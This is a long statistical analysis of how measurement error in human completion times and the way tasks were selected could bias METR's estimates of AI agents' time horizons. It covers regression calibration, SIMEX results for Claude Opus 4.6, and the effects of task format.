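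Edgerton and Jochumzen (2003), in *Estimation in Binary Choice Models with Measurement Errors*, derived a general version of this result and ran simulations that allow a check. They generated 1,000 artificial datasets for each level of reliability, with a true slope of 1 and a variance of 4 in the recorded predictor, and fitted an ordinary probit curve to each one. With 1,000 observations per dataset, the average fitted slopes match the formula closely:

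| Reliability ratio | Slope in a straight-line regression | Slope from the probit formula | Average slope in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.772 | 0.775 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.429 | 0.429 |

When a fifth of the variance is error (a reliability of 0.8), the fitted slope is more than a third too low. Edgerton and Jochumzen found that more data did not help, as the average slope was 0.640 with 100 observations and 0.625 with 10,000. Likewise, running agents on METR's tasks more often, or adding tasks with equally noisy times, would make the success curve more precise without making it steeper.

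Random error in human times moves the estimated 50% horizon away from the median task length. Its logarithm shifts by $(m-\mu)\sigma^2/\tau^2$, which is positive for an agent whose true horizon is longer than the median task and negative for one whose true horizon is shorter. If the true horizon equals the median, only the slope is wrong.

Berkson error is simpler. Among tasks with a recorded log time of $W$, the true log times are now centred on $W$ itself, with variance $\sigma^2$, and the same averaging gives

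$$P(\text{success} \mid W) = \Phi\left(\frac{b(m - W)}{\sqrt{1 + b^2\sigma^2}}\right)$$

The curve's slope flattens, but the curve still crosses 50% at $m$, so the 50% horizon is right. The flattening comes from the S-shape, since Berkson error doesn't bias the slope of a straight-line regression.

Schafer, Stefanski and Tosteson, in *A Measurement Error Model for Binary and Ordinal Regression*, derived this factor for a study of nitrogen dioxide and wheezing in 231 children. They had not measured how much gas each child breathed, so they predicted it from monitors in the kitchen and bedroom. Correcting for the prediction error did not change the slope at the precision they reported, because the slope was only 0.08. The factor depends on the product of the slope and the error, and agents' success curves are several times steeper than that.

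*Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (2014) derives the same square root for a medical trial that leaves out patient characteristics that affect the outcome. METR's tasks can be viewed the same way, because anything that makes tasks of equal recorded length differ in difficulty for agents will flatten the average curve. Errors in human times are only one such cause, so a shallow slope is poor evidence of how noisy the times are.

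### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates for METR's suite. Let the median task take one hour and let $\tau = 1.7$ in natural logs, so 95% of tasks truly take between about 2 minutes and 28 hours, roughly the range of HCAST. Let $\sigma = 0.8$, close to METR's figure for a single baseline, and let $b = 0.6$, which corresponds to a logistic slope of about 1.

The reliability ratio is then $2.89/(2.89 + 0.64) = 0.82$. Classical error reduces the probit slope from 0.6 to 0.45, which is equivalent to reducing a logistic slope from about 1 to 0.74. The table gives the resulting horizons for three agents, and those that Berkson error of the same size would produce.

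| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True 50% horizon | 7.5 min | 1 h | 8 h |
| With classical error | 4.7 min | 1 h | 12.7 h |
| With Berkson error | 7.5 min | 1 h | 8 h |
| True 80% horizon | 1 min 51 s | 15 min | 1 h 58 min |
| With classical error | 44 s | 9 min | 1 h 57 min |
| With Berkson error | 1 min 35 s | 13 min | 1 h 41 min |

Classical error makes the strongest agent's 50% horizon 58% too long and the weakest agent's 37% too short. It also flattens the curves, which cuts agent B's 80% horizon from 15 minutes to 9. Agent C's curve is just as flat, but it has also shifted towards longer times, so its 80% horizon hardly changes. For an agent with a much longer horizon than agent C's, the 80% horizon would be too long as well. Berkson error shortens every agent's 80% horizon by 14%.

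These results are sensitive to the amount of noise. If every task had three baselines, $\sigma$ would be 0.45 and agent C's measured horizon would be 9.3 hours. If every human time were an estimate with purely classical error, $\sigma$ would be 1.05 and the measured horizon would be 17.7 hours.

The reliability ratio depends on how widely the tasks vary in length, not only on how people are timed. The same baseliners produce a high ratio on a suite that runs from seconds to days and a low one on a suite of tasks that all take about an hour. Carroll and Ruppert strongly warn against borrowing a ratio from another population.

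A published result puts a lower bound on the ratio for METR's original suite. Log human time accounted for 83% of the variation in average success on the tasks. Classical error that is unrelated to the agents' results makes this share $\lambda$ times what it would be with the true times. The share for the true times cannot exceed 100%, so $\lambda$ must have been at least 0.83. However, much of the spread in human times comes from the very short SWAA tasks, which raise the ratio for the whole suite without making the times of eight-hour tasks any more accurate. For a strong agent, whose success rate falls among the longer tasks, the relevant ratio is the one for those tasks, which is probably lower.

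### Regression to the mean among the longest tasks

Agent C's inflated horizon is a case of regression to the mean. In the example, tasks with a recorded time of 16 hours have a median true time of 9.7 hours. Their true times vary widely, with 80% between about 4 and 24 hours, but about three in four are below 16 hours.

This happens because medium tasks outnumber long ones. On a log scale, the example has almost four times as many tasks around 8 hours as around 32 hours. A recorded time of 16 hours could come from an 8-hour task recorded at double its true length or a 32-hour task recorded at half. Both errors are equally likely for any one task, but there are many more 8-hour tasks, so the recorded time is more likely to come from one of them.

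By the same calculation, a task recorded at 12.7 hours typically takes 8 hours. An agent with a true horizon of 8 hours therefore succeeds on half of the tasks recorded at 12.7 hours, and the fitted curve puts its horizon at 12.7 hours. A task recorded at 4.7 minutes, by contrast, typically takes 7.5 minutes, so the weakest agent looks weaker than it is.

A real suite isn't normally distributed, but a more general result, known as Tweedie's formula, covers any distribution of true times as long as the error is classical and normal:

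$$E[X \mid W] = W + \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{dW}\log f(W)$$

Here $f$ is the density of recorded log times. On average, the true time differs from the recorded time in the direction where recorded times are more common, and the difference is larger when the density changes steeply or the error is large. The number of tasks in METR's suite falls quickly at the longest times, so if the errors there are classical, the formula implies that the longest recorded times are mostly too long.

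The formula also explains an exception that surprised Stefanski and Carroll: error can make a logistic curve steeper if most cases have a probability very close to 0 or 1. Suppose that a suite contains only very short and very long tasks. A task whose recorded time falls in the gap between them almost certainly belongs to the nearer cluster, so success drops more abruptly across the gap than it would with true lengths. METR's suite has a gap between the SWAA tasks and most of HCAST, but this probably matters little for current agents, since they succeed on nearly everything on both sides of it.

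METR expects both main effects in its own data. It thinks the human times for most of its longest tasks are probably overestimates, and it expects noise to raise the 50% horizons of the most capable agents and to lower 80% horizons in general. Its simulations, which use the SIMEX method, are consistent with this. In a much cruder test, METR capped every human time at eight hours and refitted the curves. The 50% horizons of recent agents fell by 10% to 15%, while those of older agents and the 80% horizons changed less.

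The cap is a weak test for overestimated task times. Shortening the times of the longest tasks would lower strong agents' horizons even if those times were correct, so the fall isn't evidence of overestimation. An eight-hour cap also misses errors in shorter recorded times, such as six hours for a two-hour task. However, some agents kept a 50% horizon above eight hours, so a few greatly exaggerated times cannot be the only reason for their long horizons.

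A more serious doubt is what kind of error the times contain, because 26 of the 31 times of eight hours or more are estimates. To the extent that those estimates are best guesses, the true times scatter evenly around them (Berkson error), there is no regression to the mean, and the 50% horizons of the strongest agents are about right. To the extent that they are noisy guesses (classical error), the horizons are too long, possibly by more than in the worked example. The same log standard deviation of 1.05 is consistent with no inflation or with a horizon twice as long as it should be. The inflation at the top of METR's chart therefore depends on how a few researchers arrived at 26 numbers, so checking those estimates better would be more useful than building a more elaborate model of the curve.

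### Whether error in the times could create the decline

Random error can distort a decline, but it cannot create one as long as it is unrelated to the agents' results. Suppose an agent succeeded on half of all tasks, whatever their true length. Tasks with short recorded times and tasks with long ones would each be a mixture of true lengths, with a success rate of 50% in both groups. The curve would therefore stay flat, however large the error. In the formula for classical error, $b_{\text{obs}}$ is likewise zero whenever $b$ is zero.

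A test of whether success falls with recorded time therefore remains valid. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* makes this point about studies of diet and disease, where noise in a single predictor does not raise the false-positive rate but makes real effects harder to detect. METR's decline is far too strong for this loss of statistical power to matter. If random error were the only problem with the human times, the true decline would be steeper than the published one.

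This guarantee covers a single predictor, so it fails when an analyst compares different kinds of task while adjusting for length. Suppose one kind has a median true time of 15 minutes and another four hours, with the same spread and noise as in the worked example. Among tasks with a recorded time of one hour, the typical true time is 47 minutes for the shorter kind and 77 minutes for the longer kind. An agent would do worse on the longer kind even if only length affected its success, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that this kind is harder for AI than other tasks of equal length. Carroll and Ruppert derive this bias for medical studies that compare two groups of patients. The same bias affects any claim that agents struggle with a category of work more than its length explains, if tasks in that category tend to be long.

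The guarantee also depends on the error being nondifferential, which means that once we know a task's true human time, knowing its recorded time doesn't help predict whether agents succeed. This is plausible for baselines, since a contractor's slow afternoon doesn't affect whether GPT-5 solves the task a year later. It is less plausible for estimates, because a researcher may lengthen an estimate after watching agents fail the task, or shorten it after watching them solve it easily. The recorded time then partly reflects the agents' results, so success will appear to decline with recorded time even if true length has no effect.

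How large would this bias have to be? Suppose, as an extreme case, that true length has no effect, that agents always solve half the tasks and never solve the other half, and that estimators give unsolved tasks times that are longer by a factor $k$ than those of solved tasks of the same true length. If recorded log times within each half are normal with the variance of the worked example, 3.53, success follows an exact logistic curve in recorded time, with slope

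$$\beta = \frac{\ln k}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Doubling the times of unsolved tasks ($k = 2$) produces a slope of about 0.2. A slope of 0.8, at the low end of what METR found in 2025, would require a factor of about 17. Hindsight would not inflate estimates that much, and the times of the baselined tasks were measured, so this kind of error cannot explain the decline as a whole. It could still steepen the curve among the longest tasks, where most times are estimates. Choosing long tasks because agents fail them would have a similar effect even if every recorded time were exact.

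Carroll and Ruppert point out that nobody can test whether error is nondifferential without some tasks whose true times are known. The order of events can still be checked. On tasks with both an estimate and a baseline, the estimate came first, so the baseline could not have influenced it, but the agents' results might have. Agents had already attempted the 26 tasks whose human times METR revised for version 1.1. That doesn't show that the results affected the revisions. Estimators could rule this out by fixing each time before any agent attempts the task and leaving later revisions to someone who hasn't seen the results.

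## Corrections from errors-in-variables statistics

Classical error distorts the success curve in a known way, so one can calculate the true curve from the distorted one. Errors-in-variables statistics, the branch that deals with noisy predictors, offers several ways of doing this, all of which require the size of the error. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, points out that recorded times and agents' results are not enough to estimate the error variance unless one assumes particular shapes for the curve and the distributions. Otherwise, the variance has to come from repeated measurements or some other outside source. METR has measured it for both baselines and estimates, but the corrections also depend on whether the error is classical or Berkson.

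### Regression calibration

Regression calibration replaces each recorded time with the best estimate of the true time, then fits the usual curve to those estimates. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) credits Ross Prentice with introducing the method in 1982 and describes it as one of the most widely used corrections. The method needs either the true values for some cases or a second measurement whose error is independent of the first measurement's error.

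To correct human times, one first estimates the error variance $\sigma^2$ from tasks with several baselines. Subtracting $\sigma^2$ from the variance of the recorded log times gives the variance of the true log times, and dividing this by the recorded variance gives the reliability ratio $\lambda$. One then replaces each recorded log time $W$ with $\mu + \lambda(W - \mu)$, which moves it towards the average $\mu$.

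How far the correction moves a task's human time depends on where that time came from. The table uses METR's error figures and the spread of task times in the worked example, where the median task takes one hour.

| Source of the human time | Recorded as 15 min | Recorded as 4 h | Recorded as 16 h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three baselines | 16 min | 3.7 h | 13.3 h |
| One baseline | 19 min | 3.1 h | 9.9 h |
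| Estimate with classical error | 22 min | 2.7 h | 7.4 h |
| Estimate with Berkson error | 15 min | 4 h | 16 h |

The correction can change the order of tasks, so that a 16-hour task with a noisy estimate ends up shorter than a 12-hour task that one person completed. Standard versions of the method assume that all measurements are equally noisy, but *Generalizations to Corrections for the Effects of Measurement Error* (2021) shows how to adapt it to measurements of unequal quality.

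In the worked example, regression calibration lowers agent C's 50% horizon from 12.7 hours to the correct 8. It only partly corrects the slope, which rises from 0.45 to 0.55 when the true value is 0.6, so the corrected 80% horizon is 1 hour 44 minutes instead of the true 1 hour 58 minutes. The slope remains too low because tasks with the same best guess still differ in true length. *Bayesian correction for covariate measurement error* (2016) describes the method as consistent in linear regression but only approximately so in logistic regression. Multiple imputation, a related method, restores the missing variation by drawing several plausible true times for each task instead of using one guess.

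Correcting the bias also makes the result less precise. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* gives an example from a hospital's records of pregnant women, where a single blood pressure reading had a reliability of 0.6. Before correction, a 10-point rise in blood pressure was associated with a 1.18-unit rise in creatinine, a marker of kidney function (95% interval 0.14–2.23). Regression calibration raised the estimate to 2.04 and widened the interval to 0.23–3.91.

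The log times of METR's tasks are not normally distributed, which also makes the correction harder. How far to adjust a long task's time depends on how quickly the number of tasks falls off at that length, and there are only 31 tasks of eight hours or more to estimate this from. METR used a method that avoids modelling the distribution.

### Simulation-extrapolation

Cook and Stefanski (1994), in *Simulation-Extrapolation Estimation in Parametric Measurement Error Models*, introduced simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, to a wide audience. An analyst deliberately adds random noise to the recorded times, refits the curve and notes the new horizon, then repeats this with more noise. The results show how the horizon changes with the amount of noise, and extending that trend back to no noise gives an estimate of the horizon without measurement error.

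Let $\zeta$ be the variance of the added noise as a multiple of the error variance $\sigma^2$ already in the data. (METR writes $\lambda$ for this multiplier, which is unrelated to the reliability ratio.) The total error variance is then $(1+\zeta)\sigma^2$. The original data have $\zeta = 0$, data with twice the error variance have $\zeta = 1$, and data without error would have $\zeta = -1$. Noise with negative variance can't be simulated, so the result at $\zeta = -1$ has to be extrapolated.

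The formula for classical error shows what shape to extrapolate. Putting the larger variance into it gives

$$m_{\text{obs}}(\zeta) = \mu + (m - \mu)\left(1 + (1+\zeta)\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\right)$$

The log of the 50% horizon is linear in $\zeta$, so the horizon changes exponentially. Agent C's horizon is 12.7 hours in the original data, 20.1 hours at $\zeta = 1$ and 31.8 hours at $\zeta = 2$. Each unit increase in $\zeta$ multiplies the horizon by 1.58, and extrapolating to $\zeta = -1$ gives the true value of 8 hours. The 80% horizon does not follow an exact exponential, but for agent B the same extrapolation comes within about 1% of the true value.

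In *Simulation-Extrapolation*, Stefanski and Cook (1993) work through a simpler problem where exponential extrapolation also removes all the bias. They stress that this depends on a known error variance, the right extrapolation curve and normal errors. A quadratic curve, a common choice when the right one is unknown, tends to correct too little because the true curve usually bends more sharply as the noise approaches zero. SIMEX also undercorrected in the simulations of *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, which used linear regression. Its median bias was −12.8%, compared with 1.4% for regression calibration.

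### METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6

Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, applied SIMEX to version 1.1 of the task suite in March 2026. METR's published noise model assigns a log variance of $0.78^2/n$ to a human time based on $n$ successful baselines and $1.05^2$ to an estimated time. Barry added no noise to the SWAA tasks, which METR had timed differently and which barely affect the horizons of strong agents.

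For each noise level, Barry generated 200 datasets with noisier human times and fitted success curves to all of them. A regression then related the horizons to the noise:

$$\frac{h(\zeta)}{h(0)} = e^{c\zeta}$$

Here $h(0)$ is the horizon in the original data, and the regression estimates $c$. Setting $\zeta = -1$ gives the corrected horizon, $h(0)e^{-c}$. The exponential form agrees with the formula above.

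Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon at the time, 11 hours 59 minutes. The standard logistic curve gives a corrected value of 7 hours 38 minutes, which is 36% lower, while the 80% horizon rises by 9%. Barry repeated the correction with other curves, and again without the 34 tasks that METR has made public:

| Success curve | 50% horizon, all tasks | 80% horizon, all tasks | 50% horizon, private tasks | 80% horizon, private tasks |
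|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 7 h 38 min (−36%) | 1 h 16 min (+9%) | 5 h 20 min (−26%) | 1 h 1 min (+19%) |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 7 h 4 min (−37%) | 1 h 25 min (+11%) | 5 h 9 min (−26%) | 1 h 11 min (+22%) |
| Logistic, same slope for every agent | 7 h 51 min (−6%) | 1 h 30 min (−6%) | 5 h 36 min (−3%) | 1 h 3 min (−3%) |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min (−39%) | 1 h 14 min (+9%) | 5 h 13 min (−30%) | 1 h 7 min (+20%) |
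| Local linear | none | 1 h 23 min (+23%) | none | 1 h 7 min (+22%) |

The percentages compare each result with the same curve before correction. The local linear method fits a separate straight line around each task length, using the nearest half of the data. With noisier times, its curve sometimes never fell to 50%, so there was no horizon to extrapolate. A logistic curve always crosses 50%, even when the data contain little evidence of where.

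A fall of 36% means that adding as much noise as the data already contain lengthens the horizon by about 57% on average. The effect varied widely between individual datasets, and METR reports that the middle 95% ranged from no change to an increase of 150%. The errors in METR's real human times are a single draw from such a distribution, while SIMEX estimates only the average effect. The published horizon needs no correction if the real errors happened to cancel out, but it should be 60% shorter if they lengthened it by 150%. METR gives the same uncertainty range, 0% to 60%, for the correction to the strongest agents' horizons, with about 30% as a rough central figure. For 80% horizons, it suggests an increase of about 20% and finds anything from 0% to 50% hard to rule out.

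METR noted that the correction brings the curves closer together. Four curves produced a 50% horizon on all tasks. Calculated from the percentages, those horizons ranged from about 8 hours 20 minutes to 12 hours before correction, and from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes after it. This suggests that noise explains much of the disagreement between the curves.

The shared-slope curve complicates this reading. Its 50% and 80% horizons change by the same percentage, which can happen only if the slope stays the same. Noise should flatten a refitted slope, so Barry seems to have kept the original shared slope while adding noise. With a fixed slope, a logistic fit places the horizon where the predicted number of successes matches the observed number. Scattering the human times does not change the observed number, so the horizon hardly moves. In the worked example, SIMEX with a fixed slope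 would shorten agent C's horizon by only about 9%, compared with 37% for the full correction. The 6% change is therefore weak evidence that this curve is robust to noise, and some of the agreement between the corrected horizons may be a coincidence.

METR found that noise had no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of agents before Claude Opus 4.5, so most of these agents need little correction at 50%. Noise did consistently lower the 80% horizons. Classical error would produce the same pattern.

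The size of the correction also depends on which tasks are in the suite. Removing the public tasks shortens the uncorrected horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The corrected horizon is then 5 hours 20 minutes, close to the lower end of the published interval, 5.3 hours. METR traced most of the drop to the five RE-Bench tasks, which are all public and which this agent does very well on.

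METR's cruder check, which capped every human time at eight hours, lowered recent 50% horizons by only 10% to 15%. The cap shortens an estimated time of 16 hours to eight, close to the 7.4 hours that regression calibration gives under classical error. But regression calibration would also shorten a six-hour estimate to 3.7 hours, while the cap leaves it unchanged, so it is unsurprising that the cap lowers horizons less than SIMEX does.

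### Over-correction under Berkson error

All of these reductions assume classical error. Under Berkson error, the curve crosses 50% in the right place, so the 50% horizon needs no correction. Zhao proves that SIMEX does not reveal this, because it still shows a trend as the noise increases. The noise that SIMEX adds is always classical, because it scatters the recorded times further, and it lengthens a strong agent's horizon whatever kind of error was there before. Extrapolating backwards then corrects for a bias that the original estimate did not have.

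In the worked example, suppose one researcher has data with classical error, where agent C's true horizon is 8 hours, and another has data with Berkson error, where it is 12.7 hours. If the second case has a suitable spread of true times and a suitable true slope, both researchers would see the same distribution of recorded times and the same success rate at each recorded time. SIMEX uses only these data and the error variance, so it changes the estimate from 12.7 hours to 8 for both, which is correct for the first researcher but 37% too low for the second.

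Zhao's own examples overshoot by much less, 5.5% when the error is as large as METR's baseline noise and 9.9% when it is as large as METR's estimate noise. But these percentages measure the overshoot in a different quantity, the distance on the time axis between an agent's curve for one success and its curve for two successes in two runs, which Zhao calculates from repeated runs. They set no upper limit on the overshoot in a 50% horizon.

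For Claude Opus 4.6, the correct reduction could thus be smaller than 36% even if METR's error variances are right. Baselines have classical error, so part of the correction is probably justified. The estimates affect the correction more, because they supply most of the long human times and METR assigns them the largest variance. Repeating SIMEX with noise only on the baselined tasks would treat the error in the estimates as purely Berkson, and the difference from the original result would show how much of the 36% depends on treating that error as classical.

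### Models that treat the true times as unknown

A more ambitious approach estimates tasks' true times together with agents' horizons and slopes. Each true time is a latent variable, meaning one that is inferred rather than observed. The approach combines models of how agents' success depends on true time, how true times vary across tasks and how recorded times scatter around the true ones. A Bayesian analysis then finds which combinations of these values fit the data, given assumptions made in advance about which values are plausible (priors). The resulting intervals around horizons include the uncertainty in the human times, which METR's bootstrap leaves out.

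Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a Bayesian model of task difficulty to METR's data but treated the human times as exact. Moss said that the model lacked a layer for latent human times, that its intervals were therefore too narrow, and that this "could be a big deal". Moss did not have the data to add the layer, having found only the average human time for each task and not the individual baselines. In a reply to comments, Moss added that one could still assume log-normal errors, but that with one recorded time per task the results would mostly reflect the priors.

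A small calculation shows why. Suppose the recorded log time of task $j$ is $W_j = X_j + \varepsilon_j$, where $X_j$ is the true log time. Suppose the task's difficulty for agents, expressed on the same scale, is $D_j = X_j + \delta_j$, where $\delta_j$ covers everything besides length that makes the task easy or hard for them. With enough agents, their results reveal $D_j$ quite precisely. The gap between difficulty and recorded time is

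$$D_j - W_j = \delta_j - \varepsilon_j$$

and, if the two parts are independent, its variance is the sum of theirs. If agents fail a one-hour task as often as they fail typical four-hour tasks, the recorded time may be too short, or the task may be unusually hard for its length. One recorded time per task cannot tell these apart. A second baseline can, because the disagreement between two people depends on $\varepsilon$ and not on $\delta$.

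A model that leaves out the error in human times therefore attributes all of this variance to difficulty. In a comment on Moss's post, Barry suggested that this was why Moss's 80% horizons were shorter than those from Barry's own Bayesian model. Moss had used a single spread for all tasks, so the errors in estimated times looked like extra variation in difficulty. Barry's model handled baselined and estimated tasks separately and calculated horizons only from the baselined ones. It gave recent agents 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Barry thought that part of the increase came from the model's data selection, because its 50% horizons were often somewhat longer too. Nguyen and Fithian also model latent difficulty, but they assume that the human times are measured well, so they don't correct their horizons for error in those times.

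A data science student who read Moss's post later built the missing layer, using individual baselines from METR's public data. The student reported in a comment that the log errors had much heavier tails than a normal distribution, with the longer tail on the slow side. A Student-t distribution, which allows for occasional extreme values, predicted baselines better than a log-normal, and a Weibull did worse than either. Raising the assumed standard deviation of the estimates from 0.8 to about 1.25 changed the results little.

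This is only a comment, and it doesn't report how much the new layer moved any particular horizon. The heavy tails still matter for the other corrections, because METR's SIMEX analysis assumes log-normal errors. If most baselines are close to the true time and a few are far off, extreme recorded times are less reliable than that assumption implies, and ordinary ones are more reliable.

A more complex model doesn't necessarily give a better answer. *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* (Thiébaut, Perperouglou and colleagues, 2026) compared corrections in a blinded experiment. One team simulated five datasets of 15,000 people each, with a yes-or-no outcome and a predictor whose reliability was two thirds. Three other teams tried to recover the curve without knowing its true shape. They could estimate the error from second measurements for 250 people.

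SIMEX came closest to the true curves, followed by multiple imputation. On average, regression calibration and the Bayesian models did worse than no correction at all. This reverses the ranking from the straight-line simulations, but five datasets are too few to settle which method is best. The teams also fitted much more flexible curves than METR's logistic. Thiébaut and colleagues suggest that some corrections did worse than none partly because correcting for error reduces bias but increases variance, so the corrected estimate can end up further from the truth. The same trade-off applies to METR, which has 228 tasks, few of them long, so its corrected horizons will be much less stable than estimates from 15,000 people.

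### Which measurements would settle the error variance

More baselines per task would reduce the error in the human times and make it possible to test whether the figure of 0.78 holds for long tasks. METR could check that figure only on tasks that several people had finished, and few people have finished the longest ones.

The estimated times need baselines even more. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks in version 1.1, about 66, rely on an expert's value. Timing people on the 26 estimated tasks of eight hours or more would show directly whether those estimates are too long. If their error is classical and the tasks are spread as in the worked example, a task estimated at 16 hours typically takes 7.4 hours. The natural log of the ratio of baseline to estimate would then average about −0.77 for such tasks and about −0.57 for tasks estimated at eight hours. With unbiased Berkson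 error, it would average zero. One completed baseline on each of the 26 tasks would give this average a standard error of about 0.25, small enough to tell the two cases apart fairly well.

Such a test would have to include the failed attempts, for instance through survival analysis. If METR kept only the successful baselines, even correct estimates would look too long.

If METR cannot time every task, it also matters which ones it chooses. *Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction* compares ways of choosing which cases to measure accurately, using waist measurements as a stand-in for abdominal fat. Picking extreme cases made regression calibration slightly more efficient when the error was nondifferential, but it increased the bias and made the confidence intervals less trustworthy, so the study recommends a random sample. For METR, that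 would mean drawing at random from the long tasks that have only estimated times, instead of timing those that look easiest to finish or whose estimates look most doubtful.

One full attempt at each of the 26 tasks would take at least 208 hours of paid work, going by their recorded times. All the baselines in the 2025 paper took 2,529 hours in total. Succeeding once on each task would take considerably longer than a single attempt at each, because people often failed METR's longer tasks.

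## How the choice of tasks can create or bend the decline

The choice of tasks can distort the success curve even if the human times are exact. If the long tasks in a suite are harder for agents than long tasks in general, measured success falls too steeply with length. It can even fall when length has no effect on success. The most likely cause would be a benchmark's developers choosing tasks because agents fail them.

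### Selecting tasks on failure

Suppose that task length has no effect on an agent's success. At every length, the agent has an 80% chance of success on half of the tasks and a 20% chance on the other half, so it succeeds on 50% of tasks, whether short or long. A developer keeps every short task but wants the long ones to be challenging, so the developer writes 1,000 long tasks, runs the agent twice on each, and keeps only the tasks that the agent fails both times.

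The agent fails both trial runs on 4% of the easier tasks (0.2 × 0.2) and 64% of the harder ones (0.8 × 0.8). That leaves 20 of the 500 easier tasks and 320 of the 500 harder ones. The agent's success rate on these 340 tasks in the trial runs is zero, because the developer kept only tasks it failed both times. On a fresh run of each task, the expected number of successes is 20 × 0.8 + 320 × 0.2 = 80, a success rate of 23.5%.

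The rise from 0% to 23.5% is regression to the mean, since some of the failures were bad luck that does not repeat. The remaining gap between 23.5% and 50% is due to selection, because the long tasks in the suite are now mostly hard, and more runs will not change that. If the short tasks take 15 minutes and the long ones eight hours, the fitted curve has a slope of 0.34 and a 50% horizon of 15 minutes, even though task length does not affect this agent's success.

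More generally, if $p$ is the agent's chance of success on a task and the developer keeps tasks that the agent fails $n$ times in a row, the success rate on fresh runs is

$$\frac{E[\,p(1-p)^n\,]}{E[\,(1-p)^n\,]}$$

where $E$ is the average over all the tasks the developer wrote. In the example, one failed run gives 32% and four give 20.2%.

When tasks are kept because an agent failed them, the split between bad luck and selection of harder tasks depends on how consistent the agent is. If it had a 50% chance on every task, all the failures would be luck and its success rate on fresh runs would return to 50%. If it always solved half of the tasks and never solved the rest, its success rate on the selected tasks would stay at zero. Real agents are closer to the second case. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared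 with about 60% if the runs were independent. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, sometimes solved another third, and never solved the rest. If it solves the middle third half the time, keeping only tasks that it fails twice would cut its success rate on fresh runs from 50% to 10%. Rerunning the agent on the selected tasks would therefore reveal only a small part of this bias.

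Choosing tasks based on one agent's failures also affects other agents' results, because agents tend to fail the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues report an average correlation of about 0.73 between agents in which tasks they complete, though this is partly because all agents do better on short tasks.

A filter creates a false decline only if it becomes stricter as tasks get longer. A filter that is equally strict at every length lowers the curve without tilting it. If the developer in the example had filtered the short tasks too, the success rate would have been 23.5% at both lengths.

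### How METR chose its tasks

Many benchmark developers use current AI models to filter their questions. Kwa and colleagues give the examples of HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. The developers of both removed questions that the best language models of the time could answer.

METR's staff wrote the 71 tasks in SWAA, its shortest suite, before running any AI on them, and developed the agents' prompt on a separate set of tasks. For HCAST, which supplies most of the longer tasks, METR aimed for realistic work and did not try to make the tasks as hard as possible. But in January 2026 METR wrote that "we mostly make tasks that models can't do yet", meaning tasks that models might be able to do within one or two years. It tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and AI, but acknowledges that selection bias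 is possible.

METR wrote its shortest tasks without reference to what agents could do and its longer ones with the limits of current agents in mind, which could make success appear to fall more steeply with task length. The size of the effect depends on how METR makes tasks hard. If it makes them longer, low success on long tasks is what the curve should show. If its staff discard ideas for eight-hour tasks that current agents would find easy, the suite is missing the easy long tasks. METR hasn't published a record of discarded ideas that would show how often this happens. A designer's guess about what agents can't do is at least a weaker filter than requiring two failed runs, since some of the guesses will be wrong.

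METR also dropped five of the 71 SWAA tasks because more than one of the three or four human baseliners failed each one. This can make the short end of the curve look too easy, but not by much. An agent that solves all 66 remaining tasks would score 93% on the full set even if it failed the other five.

METR confirmed that at least one person had completed each task in the 2025 suite, though some completion times do not count as baselines because the people were METR staff or worked under different conditions. This check removes impossible tasks, which are probably more common among long, complicated tasks because errors in the instructions or scoring are easier to miss there. Leaving them in would have lowered success on long tasks, so the check probably makes the measured decline gentler and more accurate.

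Removing faulty tasks after agents have attempted them can also exaggerate the decline. METR generally removed and revised tasks for version 1.1 because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily pass without doing the work. These are good reasons, but people are more likely to inspect a task when an agent's result surprises them, such as a success on a very long task or a failure on an easy one. If METR found faults that way, its corrections would remove more of the results that contradict the decline than of those that fit it. Checking every task equally thoroughly, whatever the agents' results, would avoid this.

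### Length, suite and format

The tasks differ in more than length. Every task under a minute comes from SWAA and is a single question, such as which team should look into an alert, which word completes a line of code or what a sum comes to. The tasks in HCAST and RE-Bench, which are longer, require the agent to run commands, edit files and keep track of its own work over many steps. An agent that is good at answering questions but bad at using tools would therefore show a decline with length, even if its tool use got no worse as tasks got longer.

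The results for early models look much like this. GPT-3.5 succeeded on 95% of SWAA and 1% of HCAST, and GPT-3 on 65% and 0%. Transcripts in the 2025 paper show GPT-3 failing to write a tool command in the required format even after a reminder, an error that would cause failure on a one-minute task as surely as on a one-hour task. GPT-2 could not run in METR's agent software, so METR assigned it a zero on each of the longer tasks. For these models, the fitted slope mostly reflects the drop in success from one suite to the next.

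The multiple-choice questions add a smaller distortion, because a model can get one in four right by guessing. Kwa and colleagues found that guessing affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

In Zhao's analysis of METR's data, combining tasks from different sources does not distort the results if either the mix of sources is the same at every task length or agents follow the same curve on each source. Zhao proved this for the comparison of single runs with pairs of runs, but the same reasoning applies to the ordinary success curve. METR's data don't meet the first condition, because the mix changes completely between 30 seconds and a minute. The second condition is hard to check because the sources barely overlap in task length.

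One can still ask whether success declines within HCAST, where the format stays the same. A blog post, *How to game the METR plot*, argued that the line relating average success to log human time fits only the SWAA tasks, and that the longer tasks would give an almost vertical line. A commenter tested this by refitting the line to METR's data:

| Tasks included | Fall in average success per doubling of human time | Share of variation explained ($R^2$) |
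|---|---|---|
| All three suites | 7.2 points | 0.83 |
| HCAST and RE-Bench | 7.6 points | 0.51 |
| HCAST only | 7.7 points | 0.48 |

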